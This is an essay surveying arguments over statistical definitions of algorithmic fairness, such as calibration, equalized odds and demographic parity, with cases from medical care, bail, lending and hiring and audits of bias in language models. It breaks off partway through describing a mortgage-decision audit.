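Calibration survives the counterexample, but that does not show that fairness requires it, so Hedden gives a separate argument. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% risk in one group and a 50% risk in another, the same score would be different evidence about different people, which he regards as treating them differently because of their group. He concedes that fairness may require only sufficiency, and that matching scores to actual frequencies may be a matter of accuracy instead. Calibration can also require a model to use group membership. If the coins had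 no labels, but everyone knew that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%, the only calibrated method would be to score people by room.

Hedden's claim is only about predictions, and he accepts that a court or a lender can use a fair prediction unfairly. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness and that failing another criterion can be evidence of a problem. If a fair score has bad consequences for a disadvantaged group, he would often change something other than the score. A city worried about how a congestion charge affects poorer drivers can keep the charge and cut their income tax. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate risk score and change how it uses the score or the social conditions behind it.

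### Against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, criticizes the statistic that made COMPAS notorious. He imagines a teacher marking 30 papers from each of two sections of a course. Every paper deserves either an A or a B, and in each section 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
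| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to papers that deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to suffer this mistake as an equally good student in section 1. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to prefer section 1, because the teacher would have marked his paper by the same standard there and a B would have been just as likely to be wrong. Long argues that members of a group have no complaint about unfairness between the groups if they have no reason to prefer being in the other group.

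He adds that equalizing the false positive rates would be perverse, because the teacher would have to mark section 2 more leniently or section 1 more harshly, and nobody thinks fairness calls for that. The problem is worse when selection is a benefit. Suppose officials gave money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Because the base rate of rearrest is higher among Black defendants, equal false positive rates would require a higher cut-off for them, so officials would refuse some Black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk.

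Long thinks the cut-off should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is. If detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, that damage, rather than the base rate, may justify a higher cut-off for detaining them. He allows that each false positive may also do more damage in a community that already has many. Calibration matters because without it a single cut-off does not treat people equally. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with that score would detain Black defendants on weaker evidence.

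Filbert's case depends on why the two sections differed, which the table doesn't show. Of the teacher's As, 18 out of 20 were deserved in section 1, but only 6 out of 10 in section 2. If section 2 simply had more borderline papers, Filbert would have got the same mark in either section, and Long is right. But if the teacher marked section 2 late at night and was more likely to miss the merits of a good paper, Filbert would have an excellent reason to prefer section 1, even though a B was equally reliable in both. Long has therefore shown that a procedure can be fair despite unequal false positive rates, but not that it always is. He accepts that unequal rates are a reason to examine a procedure more closely, and that a calibrated procedure can be unfair if it is needlessly inaccurate.

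### People are not coins

The best-known published reply to Hedden concerns where the probabilities come from. A court cannot release the same defendant a thousand times, the way one can toss a coin repeatedly to learn its chance of landing heads, so it relies on what other defendants did. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that this difference matters morally. They compare a car insurer that sets a driver's premium from her own record with one that uses the records of people like her. They regard the second practice as wrong unless something outweighs it, because it makes her pay for what others did and so fails to treat her as an individual. Preventing serious crime might outweigh it, but perhaps only if the harm from mistakes falls proportionately on different groups, and equalized odds could be the right test of that.

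The reply shows that the coins alone do not settle the question for predictions based on other people's data, but it does not show that equalized odds is ever required, nor do Viganò and colleagues claim this. Hedden's loan-default version is also harder to dismiss on these grounds, because a lender could train the algorithm on other people's records and randomly assigning people to rooms would still seem to create no unfairness. The right to be treated as an individual is disputed too. Viganò and colleagues acknowledge that the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer doubts that it marks a clear difference, since people have to use generalizations to interpret even evidence about one person.

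Hedden also notes that nobody has been oppressed for being in room A, and that the room does not affect how a coin lands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes two wrongs that could not arise in his example. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. Grant is concerned with poor people who would repay a loan but cannot prove it, because they share a neighborhood and other features with people who would not repay. Hedden could reply that the fault lies with society or the decision to use the model, not with the prediction. This is partly a dispute about what to call unfair. But a lender that chose not to collect better data on poor applicants cannot defend itself merely by showing that its scores are calibrated.

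Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups. Hu, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports, points out that no imperfect score is calibrated for all of these groups. In the tutoring example, 320 pupils in group B have a score of 0.5, and half of them would fail. Suppose half of these pupils are boys, and 60% of the boys and 40% of the girls would fail. The score is then accurate for group B as a whole, but not for boys or girls separately. A defender of calibration therefore has to say which groups count. Eva, who defends a related criterion, considers only socially significant groups. That limit is sensible, but it is a moral judgment. The coin example cannot support it, because the example divides people in only one way.

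The coin example also assumes perfect data, since the labels are correct and everyone can see how a coin lands. Courts have data on arrests, which are only a rough guide to crimes. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still exaggerate that group's risk of committing crimes. Long agrees, and calls such a score miscalibrated for what judges want to know. The moral case for calibration therefore applies only to the outcome that matters for the decision, which the available data may not record.

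### Belief, action and harm

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) doubts that fairness should be defined by what scores mean. Equal predictive value concerns what to believe about a person, she argues, whereas fairness usually concerns how to act. A judge who knows a defendant's risk must still decide how many harmless people to detain to stop one dangerous person. To be fair, the judge must strike this balance the same way for every group. Hellman therefore compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives. In the Broward County data, it was about 1.5 for Black defendants and 0.8 for white defendants, as one would expect if someone considered the wrongful detention of a Black defendant less serious than that of a white defendant.

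But the ratio also depends on base rates, so Hellman treats a difference between groups as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The tutoring system, for example, has identical error rates in both groups, but it makes one false positive for every false negative in group A and four in group B, only because group B has more pupils who would pass. Her position is compatible with Hedden's, since he also accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. In practice, though, an auditor who thinks only calibration matters might stop after confirming it, while one who follows Hellman would find out how the cut-off was chosen.

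In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not others. They define unfairness as a form of discrimination that treats people worse because they belong to a socially significant group, through a type of act that leaves the group worse off. They apply this definition to two cases.

In one example, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates the chance p that they will enjoy a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. The expected value of watching is 2p − 1, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. Unless the errors never move a score across 0.5, Bob will watch films he will probably dislike or miss films he would probably enjoy, so men are worse off. Men could still be worse off if error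 rates were equal. Men and women might choose equally many films they should have skipped, but if the men had a 10% chance of enjoying each of those films and the women had a 40% chance, men would lose 0.8 on average per bad choice and women only 0.2.

The other case is a judge who decides which prisoners to release on parole. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who stays in prison but would not have reoffended, and ignore all other effects on prisoners. The judge applies different cut-offs to men and women to make both error rates equal across the two groups, so the same share of prisoners who would not have reoffended stays in prison in each group. Because men and women reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, a "high risk" rating then cannot be equally reliable for both. But neither group is worse off, so there is no discrimination on Loi and Heitz's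 definition.

The second case depends on which prisoners one counts. Suppose half of the men and 80% of the women are harmless, and the judge keeps 20% of the harmless prisoners of each sex in prison. Then 10% of all the men and 16% of all the women are wrongly held, so women as a whole are worse off. Loi and Heitz acknowledge this but answer that people who will and will not reoffend may deserve different treatment, which would justify comparing only the harmless ones. They add that equalizing harm across whole groups would not require calibration either.

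The parole case does not refute Hedden either. The judge's score can be perfectly calibrated, with only the yes-or-no rating less reliable for one group, and Hedden's coin rule has that defect too. Hedden also mentions different cut-offs as one way to correct bad consequences. The case does show that calibrated scores do not settle whether the decisions based on them are fair. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen goes further, arguing that people do not ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfairly biased. He sees little reason to judge algorithms differently.

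A weaker requirement than calibration might satisfy both sides. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a condition called Spanning. Every calibrated score meets it, but unlike calibration, it is compatible with equalized odds in realistic cases. Spanning would remove much of the conflict, but only if fairness requires no more than Spanning, and showing that would take a moral argument as well as a proof.

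### What theories of justice imply

Pluralists hold that different definitions are right in different cases. They see each definition as a way of applying a deeper principle about what people owe one another, and the same principle can lead to different statistical measures when the facts differ.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, use a method that makes these connections explicit. It assigns a benefit V to each combination of decision and outcome, and then averages it within each group:

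E[V | J = j, G = g]

Here G is the group, and J either restricts the average to people with a particular outcome or decision or leaves it covering the whole group. If selection is worth 1 and rejection 0, the average over a whole group is its selection rate, and equalizing it across groups gives demographic parity. The average over people with Y = 1 is the share of them selected, and equalizing that gives equal opportunity. Choosing a definition therefore means deciding what counts as a benefit and who has a claim to it. Theories of justice differ on both questions, and on whether the averages should be equal at all.

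| Theory | What people are owed | Definition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Equality of opportunity | An equal chance for equally qualified people | Equal opportunity |
| Luck egalitarianism | No disadvantage from circumstances they did not choose | Demographic parity, if such circumstances explain the gap in base rates |
| Desert | The same treatment for the same conduct | Equalized odds |
| Priority to the worst off | Greater weight for the benefits of those who have least | The best result for the worst-served group, even if groups are unequal |
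| Sufficientarianism | Enough for everyone | A minimum rate in every group |

Each link depends on an assumption. Using equal opportunity means treating the label as a fair record of who is qualified and ignoring any injustice in how people became qualified. Luck egalitarians object to this omission. Desert supports equalized odds only if people are responsible for the outcome, as they may be for reoffending but usually are not for falling ill. Desert can also count against every group-fairness definition, since a job applicant may say she deserves to be judged on her own work and not on statistics about anyone else.

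The last two theories do not call for equality. Suppose the school has three plans, which would give tutoring to these shares of the children who would otherwise fail:

| Plan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 75% |
| 3 | 100% | 72% |

Someone who cares only about equality chooses plan 1, although plan 2 is better for both groups. John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by the position of the worst off favors plan 2. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse-served group without ignoring the other. If each percentage point for group B counts double, plan 3 scores higher than plan 2, by 244 to 240, but if it counts five times, plan 2 scores higher, by 465 to 460. A sufficientarian who considers 70% enough accepts all three plans, and one who insists on 74% accepts only plan 2. A fairness metric that measures the gap between groups captures only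 the first view, equality.

Translating a principle into statistics can also distort it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) observes that technical work often turns equal treatment into demographic parity. It objects that parity gives two groups the same results even when one has much better prospects, which is not what someone who wants neutral rules means by equal treatment. Wilms and Heitz prove that, under some fairness metrics, a decision-maker who wants the best combination of fairness and its own goals should select people with a lower chance of success ahead of others in the same group. Such a rule might score well on the metric, but someone who believes people should get what they deserve would condemn it.

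Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* that most definitions of fairness start from the wrong interests. In his view, they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit, when the question should be how automated decisions change people's welfare, both between groups and within them. A lender, for example, has its own reasons to want accurate scores, whether or not they are good for its applicants.

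### Individual and group fairness

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness do not conflict in principle. An employer who adjusts a model to select more women may seem to wrong a man by rejecting him while interviewing women with similar qualifications. Whether his complaint is justified depends on what makes two applicants similar, and that depends on how they got their qualifications.

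Suppose a college concludes that the obstacles facing applicants from group A lower their SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It can then treat an applicant from group A with 1,500 points as similar to one from group B with 1,600. If it admits the first and rejects someone from group B with 1,550, the rejected applicant can object that a less qualified person took his place only by disputing the adjustment. Binns concludes that the real disagreement is about why groups differ, and that both kinds of fairness can express either explanation.

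| Explanation of the gap | Individual fairness | Group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare people's records as they stand | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjust the records for group disadvantage | Demographic parity |

This is persuasive about individual fairness, because whoever chooses the measure of similarity can build a view of injustice into it. The group column oversimplifies. If obstacles explain 60 points of a 100-point gap, demographic parity corrects for too much and calibration for too little. Someone can also defend calibration without assuming that the gap is just. Hedden does so while allowing that injustice may have shaped people's records, because he would correct the injustice by other means.

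Binns distinguishes individual fairness from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should consider each case on its own facts. A statistical model cannot do this because it gives the same answer to everyone with the same recorded features. People who believe that a decision requires individual justice therefore have a reason not to use a model for it, whichever definition of fairness the model satisfies.

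### A contested concept, and what a pluralist owes

The philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term "essentially contested concept" in 1956 for ideas such as democracy. People share a general sense of what these ideas mean but continue to disagree, with reasons, about what they require. Naudts and Vedder (2025), in *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence*, include fairness, justice and equality among these concepts. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, both sides could agree that like cases deserve like treatment, but not on whether the same outcome or the same score makes two defendants alike.

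Contestability means that a lender or a court cannot settle which definition is right by appealing to the meaning of the word "fair". It does not prove that pluralism is true, because people can argue indefinitely about a question that has one right answer. Nor does it make every view equally good. Long's example of payments to high-risk defendants still counts against a universal rule of equal false positive rates.

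The arguments so far support a single definition most strongly for scores that people use as information. If the label is right and people agree on the relevant groups, a score that means different things for different people is hard to defend. The case is much weaker for decisions, where the harm of a mistake and the strength of people's claims vary, and where no definition has held up against the counterexamples.

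Pluralism also has a weakness, because if several definitions are legitimate, a company can calculate all eleven of Hedden's criteria and publish whichever one its system passes. Loi and Heitz say that choosing by context requires a clear account of what makes a group worse off, but they leave a general method for later work. A pluralist must at least explain why a definition suits the case, using reasons that could also count against the system. The school might defend equal opportunity by arguing that children in need have a claim to tutoring, that the serious mistake is to overlook one of them, and that failing grades record need fairly. If it then learns that teachers marked group B leniently, it can no longer justify relying on equal opportunity, even if the system still passes.

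## How does the application change which definition fits?

The school's case for equal opportunity depends on facts about tutoring that don't hold for every use of AI. Selection may help people or burden them, and each kind of mistake harms different people. Places may be limited. The label may poorly record what the decision-maker cares about, and a gap in base rates may itself result from injustice. Several of these facts vary across four common uses.

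| Use | Selection means | Harmful mistake for the person judged | Who else a mistake can hurt | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra medical care | More care | A sick patient gets no place | Other patients, if places are limited | Spending or visits |
| Bail | Detention | A harmless defendant stays in jail | Victims, if a dangerous defendant goes free | New arrest |
| Lending | A loan | Someone who would repay gets no loan | The lender, if a borrower defaults | Repayment of earlier loans |
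| Hiring | An interview or a job | A capable applicant gets no interview | The employer | Employers' past decisions |

### One table, two uses

When selection means tutoring, the main worry is children who need help and don't get it. The school misses the same share of these children in both groups, 100 in group A and 40 in group B. The 160 unneeded places in group B cost money but do little harm to the children who get them.

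Suppose the same numbers describe a welfare office that uses a model to decide which claimants to investigate for fraud. "Would fail" becomes "committed fraud", and the office investigates 500 people in group A and 320 in group B. A fifth of those it investigates in group A are innocent, compared with half in group B. If an investigation means intrusive questions and delayed payments, people in group B can complain that the office acts against them on weaker evidence. But the system satisfies equalized odds, and an innocent person has a 20% chance of being investigated in either group.

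The new use should also change the cut-off. Let m be the harm of missing someone and f the harm of wrongly selecting someone. Selecting a person whose probability of the outcome is p makes sense if p × m is greater than (1 − p) × f, so p must exceed f/(f + m). The school's cut-off of 0.3 is reasonable if missing a child is a little more than twice as bad as giving an unneeded place. An office that considers it twice as bad to investigate an innocent person as to miss a fraud should use a cut-off of two-thirds. With the tutoring scores, it would then investigate the same 500 people in group A and nobody in group B, where the highest score is 0.5. Innocent people in group A would still face a 20% risk of being investigated and those in group B none, so group A might now complain. Long would answer that the office requires the same evidence against everyone.

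Both readings assume that the label records fraud. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare model whose label covered any inaccuracy in a claim, including honest mistakes. With that label, some of the people counted as fraudsters in the table would have only misread a form.

The cause of a base-rate gap also matters, and the same kind of injustice can be an argument against demographic parity in tutoring but for it in lending. Suppose more children in group A would fail because the school has given them worse teachers. Demographic parity would either take tutoring places from group A or add places in group B, and neither would help the children the school has wronged. Lenders, however, favor people they expect to repay. If past injustice has left a group less able to repay, its members get fewer loans, and demographic parity would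 give them more.

### When places are limited

So far the school has had a place for every pupil above the cut-off. Suppose it has only 500 places and gives them to the pupils with the highest scores. All 500 go to group A, where half the pupils score 0.8. The school reaches 400 children who would fail without help, but misses all 200 such children in group B. Equal opportunity would instead require about 305 places for group A and 195 for group B. The school would then reach 49% of such children in each group, or about 340 in total, which is about 60 fewer than when it selects by score alone. It would also turn away children with an 80% risk of failing while accepting others with a 50% risk.

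The problem grows when there are several kinds of help and people benefit from them differently. In *Trade-offs Between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation*, Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues (2022) studied 3,375 homeless households in one American metropolitan area. Caseworkers could offer up to two years of transitional housing with intensive support, six months in a rental unit, or a bed in an emergency shelter. An earlier model had estimated each household's chance of staying out of the homeless system for two years after each service.

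Mashiat and colleagues compare two definitions. Improvement fairness requires groups to gain equally, on average, over the service that would help them least. Regret fairness requires them to fall equally short, on average, of the service that would help them most. For any household, the gain and the shortfall add up to the gap between its best and worst options. If the average gap differs between groups, no allocation can satisfy both definitions.

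The average distance was 7 percentage points for households without children and 4 for households with children. If both groups gained equally, households without children would fall 3 points further short of their best option than households with children. If both fell equally short, households without children would gain 3 points more. The caseworkers' allocation favored one group when measured by gains and the other when measured by shortfalls. These figures depend on the model's estimates of how households would have fared under services they did not receive, but the same arithmetic applies to any estimates. In a simulation, Mashiat and colleagues also found that measuring benefits as ratios instead of differences could reverse which group a random allocation appeared to favor.

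### Medical care and the cost label

In medicine, the strongest candidate is calibration to health, which means that patients with the same score are equally ill on average. It fits because doctors use scores as information and most people think sicker patients should come first. Wilms and Heitz add that a treatment with severe side effects helps patients who have the disease and harms those who don't. For such a treatment, equal opportunity is a poor guide because it ignores patients who are treated unnecessarily.

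The best objection is that a calibrated score can still leave one group without care. If a hospital knows less about some patients, perhaps because they see doctors less often, their scores will cluster near the average and few will reach a high cut-off. The school with 500 places is an extreme example of this. Calibration is also of little use if the label is wrong, as in a well-known case from 2019.

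Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial model that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, 2019). By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year. They obtained scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the program and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%.

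The model did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, and those predictions were well calibrated. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

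Both findings are possible because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. The difference was $1,801 a year among patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and child care, and to distrust and discrimination. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs. A hospital that checked calibration only against recorded costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

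The researchers then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. For each, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in this group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
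| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but changed the other columns much less. The study's more famous figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. None of the new models came close to 46.5%.

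Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

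Later work has looked for ways to catch such labels before anyone uses them. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed conventional validity checks because it reliably measures how much care people use. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could identify the least biased of the three labels from samples as small as 1,024 patients. Coston proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts acceptable outcomes better than an unacceptable one, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing is inconclusive, because a model that does predict the right outcome can still fail.

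A 2024 US federal rule forbids health providers to discriminate through tools that support decisions about patient care. The federal health department announced that the rule's core protections remained in effect after a court struck down provisions on gender identity (HHS, 2026).

### Bail

For bail decisions, sufficiency with a single cut-off is a stronger candidate than equal false positive rates. A judge then detains only people whose risk of a new crime is above a certain level, whatever their group. Equal false positive rates are appealing because each false positive is a harmless person in jail, but Long argued that they can require judges to apply different standards of evidence to different groups.

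The best objection is that courts cannot tell whether a score meets this standard, because they have records of arrests, not crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research in Seattle, where police concentrated in certain areas and so arrested Black people who delivered drugs at a higher rate than white people who did the same.

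They also show that extra data can make the problem worse. Two defendants might have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If neighborhood has little effect on behavior, that defendant has probably committed fewer crimes, because a crime is more likely to lead to an arrest where policing is heavy. He is therefore less likely to commit another. But the police are more likely to arrest him again, so a model trained on arrests will give him a higher score if its data includes his neighborhood. Leaving the neighborhood out would make the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

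The general condition for excluding a feature is that, with the other features held fixed, it predicts a higher value of the label but a lower value of the true outcome, or the reverse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this condition with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county, but they had to simulate the crimes. Their analysis therefore shows the conditions under which a court should exclude neighborhood, but not whether a particular court meets them. To decide, a court needs a view of how policing works in its area, which it cannot get from testing the model's accuracy on arrests.

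### Lending

Equal opportunity is the strongest candidate in lending. People who would repay have a good claim to a loan, and refusing them also costs the lender business. In Reich and Vijaykumar's test, the rule cost the lender little.

The best objection to equal opportunity is that it doesn't account for borrowers who default, though a default can ruin a person's credit for years. A lender that lowers its cut-off for one group approves more members who would repay, but also more who would not. If the additional borrowers have a 60% chance of repaying, four default for every six who benefit. A rule meant to help the group may therefore leave some of its members worse off. The repayment data are also incomplete, because lenders learn who repays only among the people they approved. They have to estimate how many creditworthy applicants they turned away, and a mistake in that estimate can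 make approval rates for creditworthy applicants look equal across groups when they are not.

*Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions* (2019) used credit risk to examine three definitions that their proponents had offered as universal. It concluded that the desired outcomes and trade-offs have to be specified for each domain.

### Hiring

An employer rarely knows how well the applicants it rejected would have done, so hiring models often learn from past hiring decisions. If those decisions were biased, equal error rates mean only that the model reproduces them equally accurately for each group. Coston cites Amazon's recruiting model, which marked down applications from graduates of women's colleges. The strongest option is therefore conditional demographic parity among applicants with the qualifications the job needs, because it does not depend on past decisions.

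Hardt and colleagues raised the best objection to demographic parity, which is that an employer can select applicants from each group at the same rate while choosing carelessly within one group. A related problem arises when a developer equalizes the groups' rates in the training data and expects the resulting model to be fair.

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach with data from an earlier experiment on age discrimination. Researchers had sent 40,208 fictitious résumés, with comparable skills but different ages, to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Callback rates were 18% lower for applicants aged about 50, and 35% lower for those aged about 65, than for those aged about 30.

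Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks, as a firm might to automate its past practice. They used a common remedy for bias, deleting older applicants without a callback from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Each model then selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores. They measured fairness as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones.

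With employers' actual decisions as the label, the metric was −3.1 percentage points for a random forest, a standard type of model, so the model seemed to favor older applicants slightly. But some younger applicants had received callbacks only because of their age, and selecting them counted as correct. To fix the label, the researchers estimated how much age had affected each decision, then reassigned callbacks from younger to older applicants until the rates were equal. Against the corrected label, the same model favored younger applicants by 4.2 points, and a neural network favored them by 9.5. A firm that relied on its own records could therefore have misjudged which group its model favored.

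The error grew when the two groups had different skills. In one test, the researchers sampled the data so that 90% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill employers valued. The neural network's gap was −11 points with the original label and 27 points with the corrected one.

Training the random forest on corrected labels reduced its gap from 4.2 points to 1.7. This somewhat overstates the benefit of the correction, because the same procedure corrected both the training and test labels. The correction also relies on the experiment's use of equally good résumés, which makes equal callback rates the right target. A firm can't assume that its real applicants are equally good. The main finding is better supported than the correction, because the experiment independently establishes that employers' decisions were biased by age.

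The right comparison can also change between stages of hiring. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited seven stages at Barcelona's public employment agency, including automated shortlisting, staff decisions and employers' choices. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) reports that the audit found overall parity between men and women could hide gaps by age, salary level and particular combinations of characteristics. An employer that tests only its shortlisting model would not learn whether qualified people reached the model, or whether staff overrode its choices more often for one group.

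### One method across eight datasets

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested the same remedy across different applications. The method gives each group its own cut-off after training, so that decisions come closer to demographic parity or equalized odds. The eight evaluations covered criminal justice, income, law students, consumer loans, farm loans, a benchmark collection, health care and school grades. Two used the same law-school data, so there were seven independent sources. With up to three standard models for each, there were 21 combinations. The results for demographic parity depended on the size of the original gap in selection rates.

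| Gap before | Combinations | Gap narrowed | Gap widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 points | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 to 20 points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Less than 5 points | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Most of the failures in the first row came from how Narla measured the gap. The metric compares the most and least favored groups, however small they are, and the COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the gap narrowed in 13 of the 14 combinations. The last failure disappeared when he chose the cut-offs using records not used to train the model.

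The evidence that the method harms systems that are already nearly fair is weaker. The three gaps that widened grew by about 2 points or less, and none ended above 3.1. Two of them concerned farm loans to different types of business, which are not protected groups.

The effect also depended on the definition. For one model of school grades, the method cut the gap in error rates by 64% when the target was equalized odds, but cut the gap in selection rates by only 9% when the target was demographic parity. For one health-care model, the corresponding figures were 12% and 81%. The health-care label was use of medical services, which is open to the same objection as cost. The study therefore can't show which definition suits which domain, but it shows that developers can't assume a method that worked in one domain will work in another.

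The consumer loans show that a good result on a fairness metric may not be good for borrowers. One model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. The method brought this ratio to 0.97, close to perfect parity, but it also raised the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers defaulted. Narla notes that the method also changed what the cut-offs were meant to maximize, which may explain part of the rise. A lender that refused everyone predicted to default would refuse rich and poor applicants at similar rates under the adjusted model, but would refuse many more of both than under the original.

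## Can one general-purpose model be fair in every use?

To fill in the tutoring table, the school needed a population of pupils, a decision about each one, and an outcome to compare with that decision. A language model has none of these until someone uses it for a particular task. The same model may screen résumés, answer a patient's question about chest pain and write a children's story. A story has no false positive rate, and the base rate in résumé screening depends on who is hiring and who applies.

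In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) go through the main definitions of fairness in turn and argue that no general-purpose language model can meet even one of them across all its uses.

### The case against general fairness

Unawareness, which requires a model not to use sensitive attributes such as sex, is the easiest definition to rule out. A lender can delete the column for sex from its records, but ordinary text has no such column, and language models can guess a writer's age, sex and location from Reddit posts. Removing the clues would also remove information that readers need. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Alice found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Without the mention of Portugal, a reader can't work out that she went to Brazil.

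Group-fairness definitions can only be tested on a specific population. A court can test a risk score on defendants from its own county, though the score may be unfair in another county with a different mix of defendants. The developer of a language model has no such population to test it on, because the training text is not a sample of any identifiable set of people and users may apply the model to anyone.

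Individual fairness requires a measure of how alike two people are, and the right measure changes with the task. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if she had belonged to another group. Checking this requires knowing how group membership affects everything else about her, which is hard to establish even for one task.

Developers could instead try to remove group information from the model's internal features, the numbers it computes from its input. But a lender may have to ignore sex, while a doctor needs to know whether a patient is pregnant. If developers removed every characteristic that is sensitive in some use, the model would have little information left to use.

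Another definition, from research on search engines, requires a system to give the people who produce content a fair share of exposure. This still makes sense when someone asks a chatbot for coffee shops in San Francisco, because she may visit one. But if she asks how to roast coffee beans, the chatbot can answer with information from websites without sending her to any of them. The websites' exposure is then equal only because none of them gets any.

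The argument about unawareness is very strong. The argument about group fairness is partly practical, because there are too many combinations of populations, tasks and characteristics for anyone to check. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically and that a new framework might avoid the difficulties. Their conclusion also leaves room for fairness in a particular use. Once an employer applies a model to its own applicants, an auditor has a specific population and decision to examine and can count outcomes for each group. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend tests for specific uses and want developers to share data on how people use their models. They also suggest having AI run such tests on a large scale, but warn that the AI could repeat its own blind spots.

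### Audits of hiring and lending

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 language models whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. They used about 6,000 real job advertisements and 24,024 pairs of résumés that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or distinctively white. They defined fairness as an equal callback rate for the two sets of names, which is conditional demographic parity with all qualifications held fixed.

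The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, none significantly favored white names and nine significantly favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but a single model represents the older generation.

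Equal callback rates can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. Among the later models, changing the name changed the decision in 2% to 15% of pairs, but many of these changes cancelled out. Llama-3.1-8B had the 15% rate, yet its gap between the groups was only 3 points. The opposite error in another pair does not help an applicant who loses an interview because of her name.

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model treats the same mortgage application alike in two neighborhoods. The researchers took 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied, all from neighborhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. Four small open models judged each application twice, once with its real neighborhood and once with a mostly white neighborhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

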